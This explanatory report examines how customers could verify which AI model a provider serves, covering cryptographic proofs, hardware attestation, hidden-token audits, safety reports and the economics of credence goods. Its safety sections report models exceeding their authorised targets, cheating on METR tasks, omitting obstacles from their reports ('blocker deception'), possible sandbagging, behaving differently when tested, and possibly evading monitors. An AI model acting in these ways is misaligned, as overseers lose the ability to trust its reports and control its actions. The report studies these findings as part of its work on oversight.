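The hash also lets the provider keep its weights secret, since nobody can recover billions of numbers from a short code. Outsiders can still confirm that the same name always refers to the same weights. Hashing alone doesn't hide a setting that has few possible values. If a model has only six reasoning levels, anyone can hash all six and see which one matches, so the provider should mix in a secret random number before hashing.

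The user then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists risks including stolen signing keys, faulty firmware and attacks that extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Song adds that the approach depends on particular Nvidia chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses for some of its Claude servers. Someone also has to read the inference program's source code, because the hardware only identifies the program and a dishonest program could report a false hash. Companies that treat their serving software as a trade secret might show it to an auditor instead of publishing it.

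Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this technology as a way to protect model weights and users' data, which gives providers another reason to adopt it. A provider that installs secure machines for that purpose would already have much of what it needs to prove which model it serves.

### What a hash of the weights leaves out

A correct hash doesn't even rule out quantization. Karvonen and colleagues made 8-bit versions of their test models by passing one setting to vLLM at startup. A provider could load the genuine 16-bit files, confirm their hash and then round the weights in memory. KV cache precision is also set at startup. The configuration file therefore has to specify the precision of both the weights and the KV cache, and the reviewed program has to apply those settings.

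None of the three Claude Code problems in spring 2026 changed the weights, so a user who checked only a hash of the weights would have seen a match throughout. A hash of the configuration could have revealed the lower default effort and the new system prompt. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning was in the program that sends requests to the model, so a provider would have to attest that program separately.

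Routers and filters often run on different machines from the model. If every answer has to carry a signed hash, a user can tell when a router has sent a request to a different model, but if only some answers carry one, the provider can use any model for the rest. Filters can block or alter an answer after the attested program has signed it. A user can detect the alteration but can't tell which filter made it.

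The evaluation report also has to identify what the evaluator tested. Abraham and Bucknall note that some of Anthropic's dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. No single hash could link all those results to the model that customers use. And if a provider edits its system prompt every week, each edit will produce a new configuration hash that doesn't match any existing evaluation.

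### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that the committed model could have produced the answer.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, multiply to give C. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes 3 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. A language model's arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication, and proof systems extend this idea to the rest. They also let the provider prove that its figures match the commitment without showing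 the matrices. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider masks the few values it does reveal with random numbers.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype system for provable inference. Pogorelec (2026) reported an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares FlashProve with another system that appeared the same month.

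| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Computation compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof checks by default | One token | Every generated token |
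| Checks the random choice of tokens | No | Yes |
| Detects an answer cut short | No | Yes |

The difference in what FlashProve and Sable check matters more here than the difference in speed. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token was the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole answer, but each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

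Sable needed 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents of computing to prove a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B. OpenAI charged about 4 cents for that many output tokens from GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, so proving every answer would more than double the price, even though Qwen2.5-32B is probably much smaller than Sol. A provider could instead prove only the answers that users pick at random after receiving them. If it proved one answer in 1,000, and each proof took 50 times as much computation as the answer, its total computation would rise by 5%. A provider that diverted 10% of requests to a cheaper model would have only a 4% chance of passing 30 of these checks, as long as each proof covered the whole answer.

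Both systems also require the provider to serve a special integer version of its model, because they prove exact integer arithmetic, while normal serving software uses floating-point numbers and gives slightly different results from run to run. A provider that adopted Sable today would have to accept a small, disclosed loss of quality to prove that it had not secretly downgraded its model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had 8.3% higher perplexity than the 16-bit original, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary 8-bit version. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions stayed within 2 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

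Song's *FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid this by checking a random sample of the ordinary floating-point computation and allowing for rounding. It also commits the provider to its hidden prompts, sampling rule and reasoning settings. However, at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for an answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make a proof take 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic downgrades are cruder than skipping part of the computation, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of it wrong. The system doesn't cover separate filter models, and its main demonstration took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

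*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise that needs much less computation. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate results, then reveals the ones along a path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography, and the provider has to reveal some of its weights.

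Full proofs have quickly become faster to generate. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focused on models the size of GPT-2, and Solberg reports that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the proving time of published systems at roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, though the systems' hardware and models differ too much for a strict ranking.

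### Counting hidden reasoning tokens

API customers can't read the reasoning tokens they pay for, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could report too many. The provider could also pad the reasoning with useless text.

*CoIn* (2025) describes an audit for both nonexistent hidden tokens and padding. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, hashes the fingerprints, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. An auditor can ask for a few fingerprints and check that they belong under that final hash, which makes it hard to bill for tokens that don't exist. The auditor also tests whether the hidden content is relevant, to catch padding. The method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but customers have to trust the auditor. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates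 how long the reasoning should have been and compares the estimate with the bill.

These audits look for overstated token counts. They can help expose a silent cut in reasoning, because a provider would have to overstate the count to hide it. If the reported counts are accurate, customers can detect the cut by logging them. Suppose a model uses 4,000 reasoning tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000. About 220 answers before a suspected change and 220 after it would give a customer an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. At $10 per million tokens, the reasoning in each batch would cost about $9. Subscribers who get no token counts can't run this test.

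An attested program could count the reasoning tokens and sign the total, which would remove the need for a separate auditor. But a low count wouldn't show why the model had stopped early. Song excludes the case where a model shortens its own reasoning under an unchanged prompt. If the developer had trained the model to do this, the hash of its weights would have changed. Easier questions would be the likelier explanation if the hashes of the weights and configuration both stayed the same.

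## Which safety guarantees still hold after a downgrade?

If the original model was too weak to do something dangerous, the downgraded model usually is too. However, it may do harmful things that the original would have refused. Filters and monitors around the model can still prevent harm, but only if the provider hasn't cut those back as well. Safety reports make claims about capabilities, refusals and safeguards, and users mostly can't check which of these claims apply to the model they are using. Two audits in 2026 found no developer whose public documents let an outsider match the model in use to the one in the safety report.

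### What a model cannot do

In tests for the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI found that Sol and Terra could discover software flaws and write parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. If a provider rounded Sol's weights or cut its reasoning, Sol would probably be even less capable of such an attack, so the finding would still hold. For the same reason, Anthropic could reasonably report the highest score from several versions of Claude Opus 4.7 on some tests of dangerous abilities. That score is a cautious estimate of what the released model can do, even if it came from a different version.

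A claim that a model can't do something is only as reliable as the testing behind it. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its actions). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Attackers who use the API can write their own harness, so a downgraded model in a good harness may do something that the original failed to do in a poor one.

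METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are also uncertain, because the model cheated so often. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. Based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. A downgrade would give METR no reason to change that conclusion.

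A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the new models scored slightly lower on some biology tests and raised sandbagging as a possible cause, though mostly out of general concern. If a model is sandbagging, it is able but unwilling to do the task, and a small change to its weights could make it willing.

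As models improve, developers can less often claim that a model is unable to cause serious harm. In July 2026, no GPT-5.6 model reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework, for cybersecurity. In November, both GPT-6.2 models did, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the framework's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's case for releasing these models therefore depends more on their behavior and the safeguards around them, and a downgrade is more likely to weaken those than to invalidate a claim of inability.

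### What a model will not do

A model's good behaviour may not carry over to its replacement. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If a reseller charged for Astra but sent a tenth of such tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate would rise from zero to about 4.8%.

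Rounding the weights of a single model has less predictable effects. At 4 bits, some small open models refused fewer harmful requests and others refused more. Testing a model before rounding may not reveal which will happen. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's answers alone can't reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update.

The paper is about updates that improve a model or adapt it to new tasks, but rounding a model's weights raises a similar problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose one model multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies it by 0.4 and then by 2.5. Both return the input unchanged, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. If a provider rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, the first model still works, but the second always returns zero. The provider could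 easily discover this by testing the rounded models, but couldn't have predicted it from the original models' answers.

Some good behaviour depends on instructions outside the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

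A company that calls GPT-6.2 Astra through the API with its own system prompt gets the same weights without the instructions in Codex. OpenAI could also lose the improvement by shortening Codex's instructions to save tokens. Providers can misjudge the effect of such edits, as Anthropic did when weeks of testing found no harm from its limit on answer length. A strict length limit might cause the same kind of omission, because a model that has to be brief could easily fail to mention the missing file.

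OpenAI moved a different protection from the prompt into the weights. It released earlier models with extra instructions to help them avoid overwriting users' data, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without those instructions. Deleting a line from the system prompt can't remove this trained behavior, though rounding the weights might weaken it. The system message still contains OpenAI's rules on when a model must ask permission before acting on a user's computer, which lets OpenAI change them quickly.

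A model's refusals can also depend on information from other parts of the system. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so it can refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI spent less on identifying those users, Astra's weights would stay the same, but fewer high-risk users would face the stricter limits.

Abbas and colleagues propose retesting the whole system after every update, using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. For each request x, the tester records the outcome g(x), such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The drift between version t and the next version is

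D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

which is the share of requests with a different outcome. For example, D was 18% for Mistral-7B when Xu and colleagues rounded its KV cache to 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues stress that drift isn't necessarily harmful, since some changes may be improvements. They use it to find the requests that someone should inspect. It also misses answers that get worse without turning into refusals, so they recommend scoring correctness separately.

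### What filters and monitors will stop

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without the filters it uses in its products, because it wanted the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. It also tested jailbreak resistance without the full set of safeguards. The scores describe only the model, and ChatGPT users have additional protection. If OpenAI weakened that protection, the scores would still be accurate, but users would be less safe.

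A filter that scans the text of a conversation is more likely to keep working after a downgrade than some other safeguards, because it can work on text from any model. The classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra read the model's internal state. Quantizing either model would alter that state through rounding, so the provider would need to test the classifiers again. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence if the provider cuts that reasoning short.

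Safeguards also cost money, so a provider may be tempted to cut them directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". The Next Web (2026) put the extra computation for safety monitoring at 20%. If monitoring adds 20 units of computation to every 100 used to run the model, checking only half of the sessions would save 10 of the 120 units, or about 8%.

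There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect, because the usual tests for a downgrade examine a model's output, which a passive monitor doesn't change.

OpenAI's safety case for GPT-5.6 relies on several barriers, since an attacker has to get past all of them to cause severe harm. But modest losses at several barriers can combine into a large one. Suppose a model helps with 1% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of the resulting answers. If the two fail independently, 0.05% of harmful requests succeed. If a downgrade doubles both failure rates, 0.2% succeed, four times as many. The true rates could be higher, because a disguised request may get past both the model and the filter.

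### When only some requests get the weaker version

Suppose that a system fails on 0.1% of risky requests in testing. The provider then sends 16% of such requests to a version that fails on 1%. The overall failure rate is

0.84 × 0.1% + 0.16 × 1% = 0.244%.

This failure rate is almost two and a half times the published rate, and about two-thirds of the failures come from the weaker version. It is plausible that 16% of requests would go to the weaker version, because Anthropic's routing error affected that share of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. However, the evidence from that incident is about the quality of the answers, not their safety.

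The calculation depends on the share of risky requests that get the weaker version, which may differ from the weaker version's share of all traffic. If a router sent 16% of all requests to the weaker version but sent half of the risky requests there because they looked easy, the overall failure rate would be 0.55%.

An average also hides differences between users. If routing is sticky, one user may get the weaker version for a whole conversation. An attacker who makes 30 independent attempts has about a 3% chance of at least one success against the tested version and a 26% chance against the weaker one.

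An outside auditor would need to send about 13,000 risky requests before the change and another 13,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.244%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### What a clean test result covers

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit. If OpenAI's result of zero for GPT-6 Astra came from 100 cases, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

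The 0.1% limit applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. If 16% of requests go to a version that nobody has tested, the 3,000 results don't rule out that it fails every time. They guarantee only that the whole system's failure rate is below 0.84 × 0.1% + 0.16 × 100%, or about 16.1%.

That limit is far too pessimistic as a forecast, since a quantized copy will probably behave much like the original, but this assumption has to be tested. If the weaker version passed 300 tests without a failure, the developer could put its failure rate below 1% and the overall rate below 0.244%. The developer could be about 90% confident that both limits hold, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

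A tester could instead send the 3,000 requests through the ordinary service, spread over many accounts and times of day, to sample the mixture of versions that customers get. A clean result would again put the failure rate below about 0.1%, but only while the mixture stayed the same.

The test requests also need to resemble real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that developers often use artificial or adversarial prompts, and that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. It recommends simulating a model's release as realistically as possible. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by taking past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and having Sol write a new final reply to each.

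OpenAI estimated from the simulation that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 ordinary conversations would contain no violations 77% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the rate had stayed the same. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. A provider could use the same method before a downgrade by having the quantized or lower-effort version write the final replies.

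### Can outsiders match a safety report to the model they use?

To apply a safety report to a product, a customer needs a chain of custody, a checkable link between the system evaluators tested and the system that answers requests. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links at nine developers, scoring them on 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosting companies on four questions about hosting. The developers averaged 44% of the available points, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest.

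| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers that distinguish versions | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A public way to match an API answer to the evaluation of the snapshot that wrote it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to particular versions | 0 |

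Most of these developers publish serious safety tests, but it can be unclear which model the results apply to. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't connect these names, so a customer can't tell which results apply to that snapshot.

Anthropic came closest to linking the model it tested to the one customers use. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which customers can call by a fixed identifier. Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability scores came from other versions. More seriously, customers can't confirm that an answer came from the tested snapshot.

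The same model can also have different safeguards depending on which company serves it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Amazon scheduled Claude 3 Haiku to stay available for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. A customer who reads only the developer's documents could be wrong about which safeguards apply or whether the model is still in use.

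One person did all the scoring for the audit. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently. The audit used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a company that scored zero may still have internal records linking its tests to its products. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples whenever every company scored zero on a question. They couldn't access parts of Meta's API, which may have lowered Meta's score.

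*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached a similar conclusion about 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). It checked whether each provider named a version in its safety evaluation, used a matching identifier in its API, and explained which changes would lead to new tests or limit the old claims. No provider met all three criteria. The two audits support each other, but both relied on public documentation, so both could have missed practices that providers don't publish.

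The ICML paper also describes four small experiments on live systems. Three showed that behaviour can vary between services running DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated requests. The fourth examined replies that steer a user towards something safe without refusing, and showed that behaviour can also vary with the type of response.

None of these differences proves that a provider downgraded a model. A model may have behaved differently in different languages since its training, and batching can change the answer to a repeated request. The paper argues that outsiders can't distinguish these causes from a downgrade without public evidence linking the service to a tested version.

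OpenAI publishes new safety results for some announced updates. Its report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and deception for the updated models. Its *Deployment safety* web page also lists an addendum for a Luna update on 29 October. These reports help customers who know which update they are using, but not when OpenAI changes precision, routing or default reasoning effort without announcing it.

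### What outside evaluators test

Outside evaluators may get access that customers don't have. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using the final checkpoint (the finished weights) and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, gave it a guide to setting up Codex, and answered questions about risk.

This access suited METR's main purpose of measuring what Sol can do. Guardrails and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, so it makes sense to remove them when testing for dangerous abilities. But a test without guardrails can't show how well they work. METR also ran its software tasks in its own harness, so the results don't show how Sol behaves in ChatGPT with OpenAI's system prompt, filters and default reasoning effort.

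METR says it tested the final checkpoint, which addresses the worry that it saw only an unfinished model. However, its account doesn't give the checkpoint's identifier or numerical precision, so customers can't compare that checkpoint with the model they are served.

METR acknowledges that its independence was limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that this review didn't change any of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

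METR also argues that pre-release tests can't establish whether future models are simply getting better at evading OpenAI's monitors. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

The GPT-6 Astra system card of 3 September 2026 includes alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and the institute's evaluation of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. These results can't cover any change made to the serving stack after OpenAI published the card.

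## How do economists study quality that buyers cannot see?

Economists compare what a seller gains by lowering quality with what the seller loses if buyers find out. By this logic, an AI provider has a reason to downgrade a model quietly if customers rarely notice or rarely leave. They also measure lost quality as a hidden price rise. This works well for a shrinking packet of biscuits but badly for a chatbot, because one downgrade can ruin some customers' work and leave others unaffected.

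### When good and bad products look alike

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof showed that hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose owners value their used cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much. Every car should sell, but buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. At a lower price, owners of the better cars drop out, and the average car on offer is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

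Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

The market for hosted open models has a similar problem, because a host can quantize a model without telling customers, serve it for less than the original, and sell it under the same name. Customers can't rely on price to tell the two apart. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models at competing hosts in three rounds. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but their answers weren't reliably better.

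In Akerlof's example, a car's quality is fixed before the sale, but an AI provider can lower quality after the customer has signed up, so choosing a good provider once doesn't solve the problem. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, and *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) applies the term to providers that covertly use cheaper models.

Akerlof lists several remedies that markets have developed, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding that brand. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller and can also signal quality, as research reviewed in *Three Ceilings* (2026) established. If a seller refunds $20 for each failure, the promise costs 20 cents per sale when 1% of products fail and $1 when 5% fail, so sellers of bad products are less willing to make it.

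### What customers learn from using a product

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only through use, such as the taste of a wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs, the standard example, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use.

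An AI service has all three kinds of quality. Before paying, a customer can look up how much text a model accepts. Once they use it, they can quickly find out whether a program it wrote runs. But someone who asks it to check a contract may never learn that it missed a clause, and few users test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. One covers goods like car repairs, where the driver can tell whether the car works again but not whether it needed such an expensive repair. The other covers goods like organic eggs, where the shopper knows what to ask for but can't tell whether the eggs are organic, even after eating them. *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls the second kind "label credence goods".

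An API customer who orders GPT-6 Sol is like the shopper. A chatbot user whose question goes through a router is more like the driver, because the provider both decides how powerful a model the question needs and supplies that model. AI providers can cheat in much the same ways as a mechanic.

| Problem | At a garage | In an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The mechanic adds oil when the car needs a new engine | A router sends a hard question to a model that is too weak for it |
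| Overtreatment | The mechanic replaces the engine when the car only needs oil | A model writes thousands of reasoning tokens about an easy question, and the customer pays for them |
| Overcharging | The mechanic adds oil and bills for a new engine | A reseller serves GPT-6 Luna and bills for GPT-6 Sol |

Silent downgrades that hurt customers involve undertreatment, overcharging or both.

### When honest selling pays

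Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when sellers of credence goods have no reason to cheat. Their model has three conditions:

- All customers are equally likely to need the expensive treatment and value a solution equally.
- Customers are in effect committed to the seller who makes the diagnosis.
- The seller either has to supply something good enough (liability) or can charge only for what was actually supplied (verifiability).

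Under verifiability, a seller's honesty depends on its profit margins. Suppose a simple repair costs a garage 2 and a major one 6. If the garage charges 6 and 10, it earns 4 on either repair and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If it charges 6 and 8, it earns 4 on the simple repair but only 2 on the major one, so it will always do the simple one. Customers who know the garage's costs can work this out from its prices and go elsewhere.

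AI providers seldom price their services this way. A subscriber pays the same for every answer, so the provider earns most on the answers that cost least to produce. If customers pay by the token and the provider earns the same percentage margin on every token, it earns most on the longest answers. A provider could remove both incentives by charging its costs plus a fixed fee per request, but customers would have to know those costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption.

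Of the three conditions, AI services come closest to meeting commitment. A chatbot chooses a model and answers in a single step, so the user has no chance to take the diagnosis elsewhere. Customers have different needs, such as a recipe or a proof, and in some economic models this leads a seller with market power to mistreat some of them. Customers also mostly can't verify which model answered, although secure hardware could make this possible. Liability would require them to show that an answer was inadequate, which is difficult when a question has no clear right answer.

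### A laboratory test of liability and verifiability

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for real money. Each group had four buyers and four sellers and played 16 rounds. A buyer had a 50% chance of needing the high-quality product, which cost the seller 6, and otherwise needed only the low-quality one, which cost 2. A product was worth 10 to the buyer if it was good enough and nothing if it wasn't. In some versions, buyers could also choose between sellers and recognise those they had dealt with before.

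The table gives efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Rule | Buyers who needed high quality but got low | Efficiency, basic version | Efficiency with competition and recognisable sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 53% | 18% | 14% |
| Liability | Impossible | 84% | 96% |
| Verifiability | 60% | 16% | 46% |
| Both | Impossible | 81% | 93% |

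In theory, either rule alone should produce full efficiency in the basic version. Liability came close, but verifiability made no difference. Most sellers chose prices that rewarded undertreatment, and the most common pair was 6 and 8. These prices look fair because they would split the gains equally if the seller were honest.

Better prices didn't solve the problem either. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 whichever product the buyer gets, yet sellers often supplied the high-quality one to buyers who didn't need it. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked seeing the buyer come out far ahead, since an honest sale of the low-quality product at 4 would have left the buyer with a profit of 6 and the seller with 2.

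Even with neither safeguard, 27% of sellers in the basic version supplied the right quality in every round. But buyers earned an average of only 1.00 per round, when they could have earned 1.60 by refusing to trade. With liability, they paid higher prices but earned 2.12.

The experiment is most relevant to products in which the provider chooses the model. Proof of which model answered would stop a provider from charging for Sol while serving Luna, but the provider could still openly send hard questions to Luna. An API customer who orders Sol by name has already decided what the task needs, so proof would probably help that customer more than verifiability helped the students.

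Liability was also stronger in the laboratory than it could be in practice. The rules made undertreatment impossible, whereas a court can only penalise it afterwards, and only if the customer can prove it. Dulleck and colleagues note that patients can't easily prove they are still in pain, and that results often depend partly on the customer's own behaviour. Both difficulties apply to AI. A vague prompt, for example, may be the cause of a poor answer.

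*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which sellers could use language models. According to *Three Ceilings*, markets with AI did better than all-human ones under transparency rules, but the advantage disappeared when sellers could obscure what the AI was doing. In the transparent version, buyers could see what goal the seller had given the model. Users of commercial chatbots often lack equivalent information because they can't see the system prompt.

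### How much a reputation is worth

A seller may also stay honest to keep its customers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) modelled this incentive, assuming that no court enforces promises and that every buyer hears about cheating by the next purchase. They found that even then, a seller stays honest only if its price is far enough above its costs, because a seller that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when customers leave.

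Here is an invented example. A provider charges a customer 10 a month. Honest service costs it 6, and a silently downgraded service costs 4. Money received a month later is worth 1% less to the provider, which gives a monthly discount factor of 0.99. The honest provider earns 4 a month, and the present value of all those payments is

4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400.

Downgrading earns an extra 2 a month. If customers discover it, they all leave, and the provider loses the honest business it would have had from the next month on, which is worth 0.99 × 400 = 396 today. With a monthly chance of discovery d, the gain and the expected loss are equal when

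2 = 396d, so d ≈ 0.5%.

Under these assumptions, reputation strongly deters cheating, because cheating is profitable only if the monthly chance of discovery is below about 0.5%. At that rate, discovery would take more than 16 years on average.

The provider has much less reason to be honest if most customers stay after discovering a downgrade. If only a tenth leave and the provider then returns to honest service, discovery costs it 39.6 instead of 396, and the threshold rises to about 5%. In that case, the provider gains from downgrading even if it expects customers to find out after about two years.

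Thin profit margins weaken the deterrent too. If competition cut the price to 6.50, the honest profit would be only 0.50 a month and all future business would be worth 50. Cheating would be profitable if the monthly chance of discovery were below about 4%, assuming discovery drove away all customers, or below about 40% if it drove away a tenth. Competition among AI providers has increased. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard index of market concentration, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. But costs have fallen along with prices, so increased competition doesn't show that margins are thin.

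The share of customers who would leave after a downgrade is uncertain. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That might mean customers are reluctant to switch, or that they care more about quality than price and would leave if quality fell. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most able to leave, since many already use several models. It predicts that large companies will switch more slowly once they have tested a model within their own systems.

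The example also assumes that customers can tell cheating from harmless changes and false alarms. Unfounded complaints weaken the deterrent because honest providers lose customers too. Suppose an honest provider has a 1% chance each month of losing all its customers to a false rumour. Its future business is then worth only about 200, and cheating is profitable unless it raises that chance above 2%.

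Reputation did little to reduce cheating in the laboratory. When buyers could recognise sellers but had no other protection, trade rose from 45% to 63% of possible cases, though sellers still undertreated buyers about as often. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments on goods whose quality buyers see after purchase, in which reputation had a large effect. With credence goods, some cheating stays hidden even after purchase, so a good reputation is worth less.

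### Lower quality as a higher price

A company that lowers quality at a constant price has in effect raised its price. If a 500-gram packet of biscuits shrinks to 450 grams, the buyer gets 10% less for the same money, and the price per gram rises by 11% (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). Statistical agencies make this adjustment for shrinking packages when they measure inflation.

Worse service at the same price is harder to record. A hotel that cleans its rooms less often still sells one night in a double room, and no label states how often the room will be cleaned. The agency would have to notice the change and then decide how much it was worth. A silent downgrade is more like the hotel than the biscuits, because the model's name and price per token stay the same.

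For products with several measurable features, economists use hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each one by comparing the prices and features of many products. Suppose AI models scoring 10 points higher on a capability scale typically cost 20% more. If a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one at the same price, its quality-adjusted price is about 17% lower (1 / 1.2 = 0.83).

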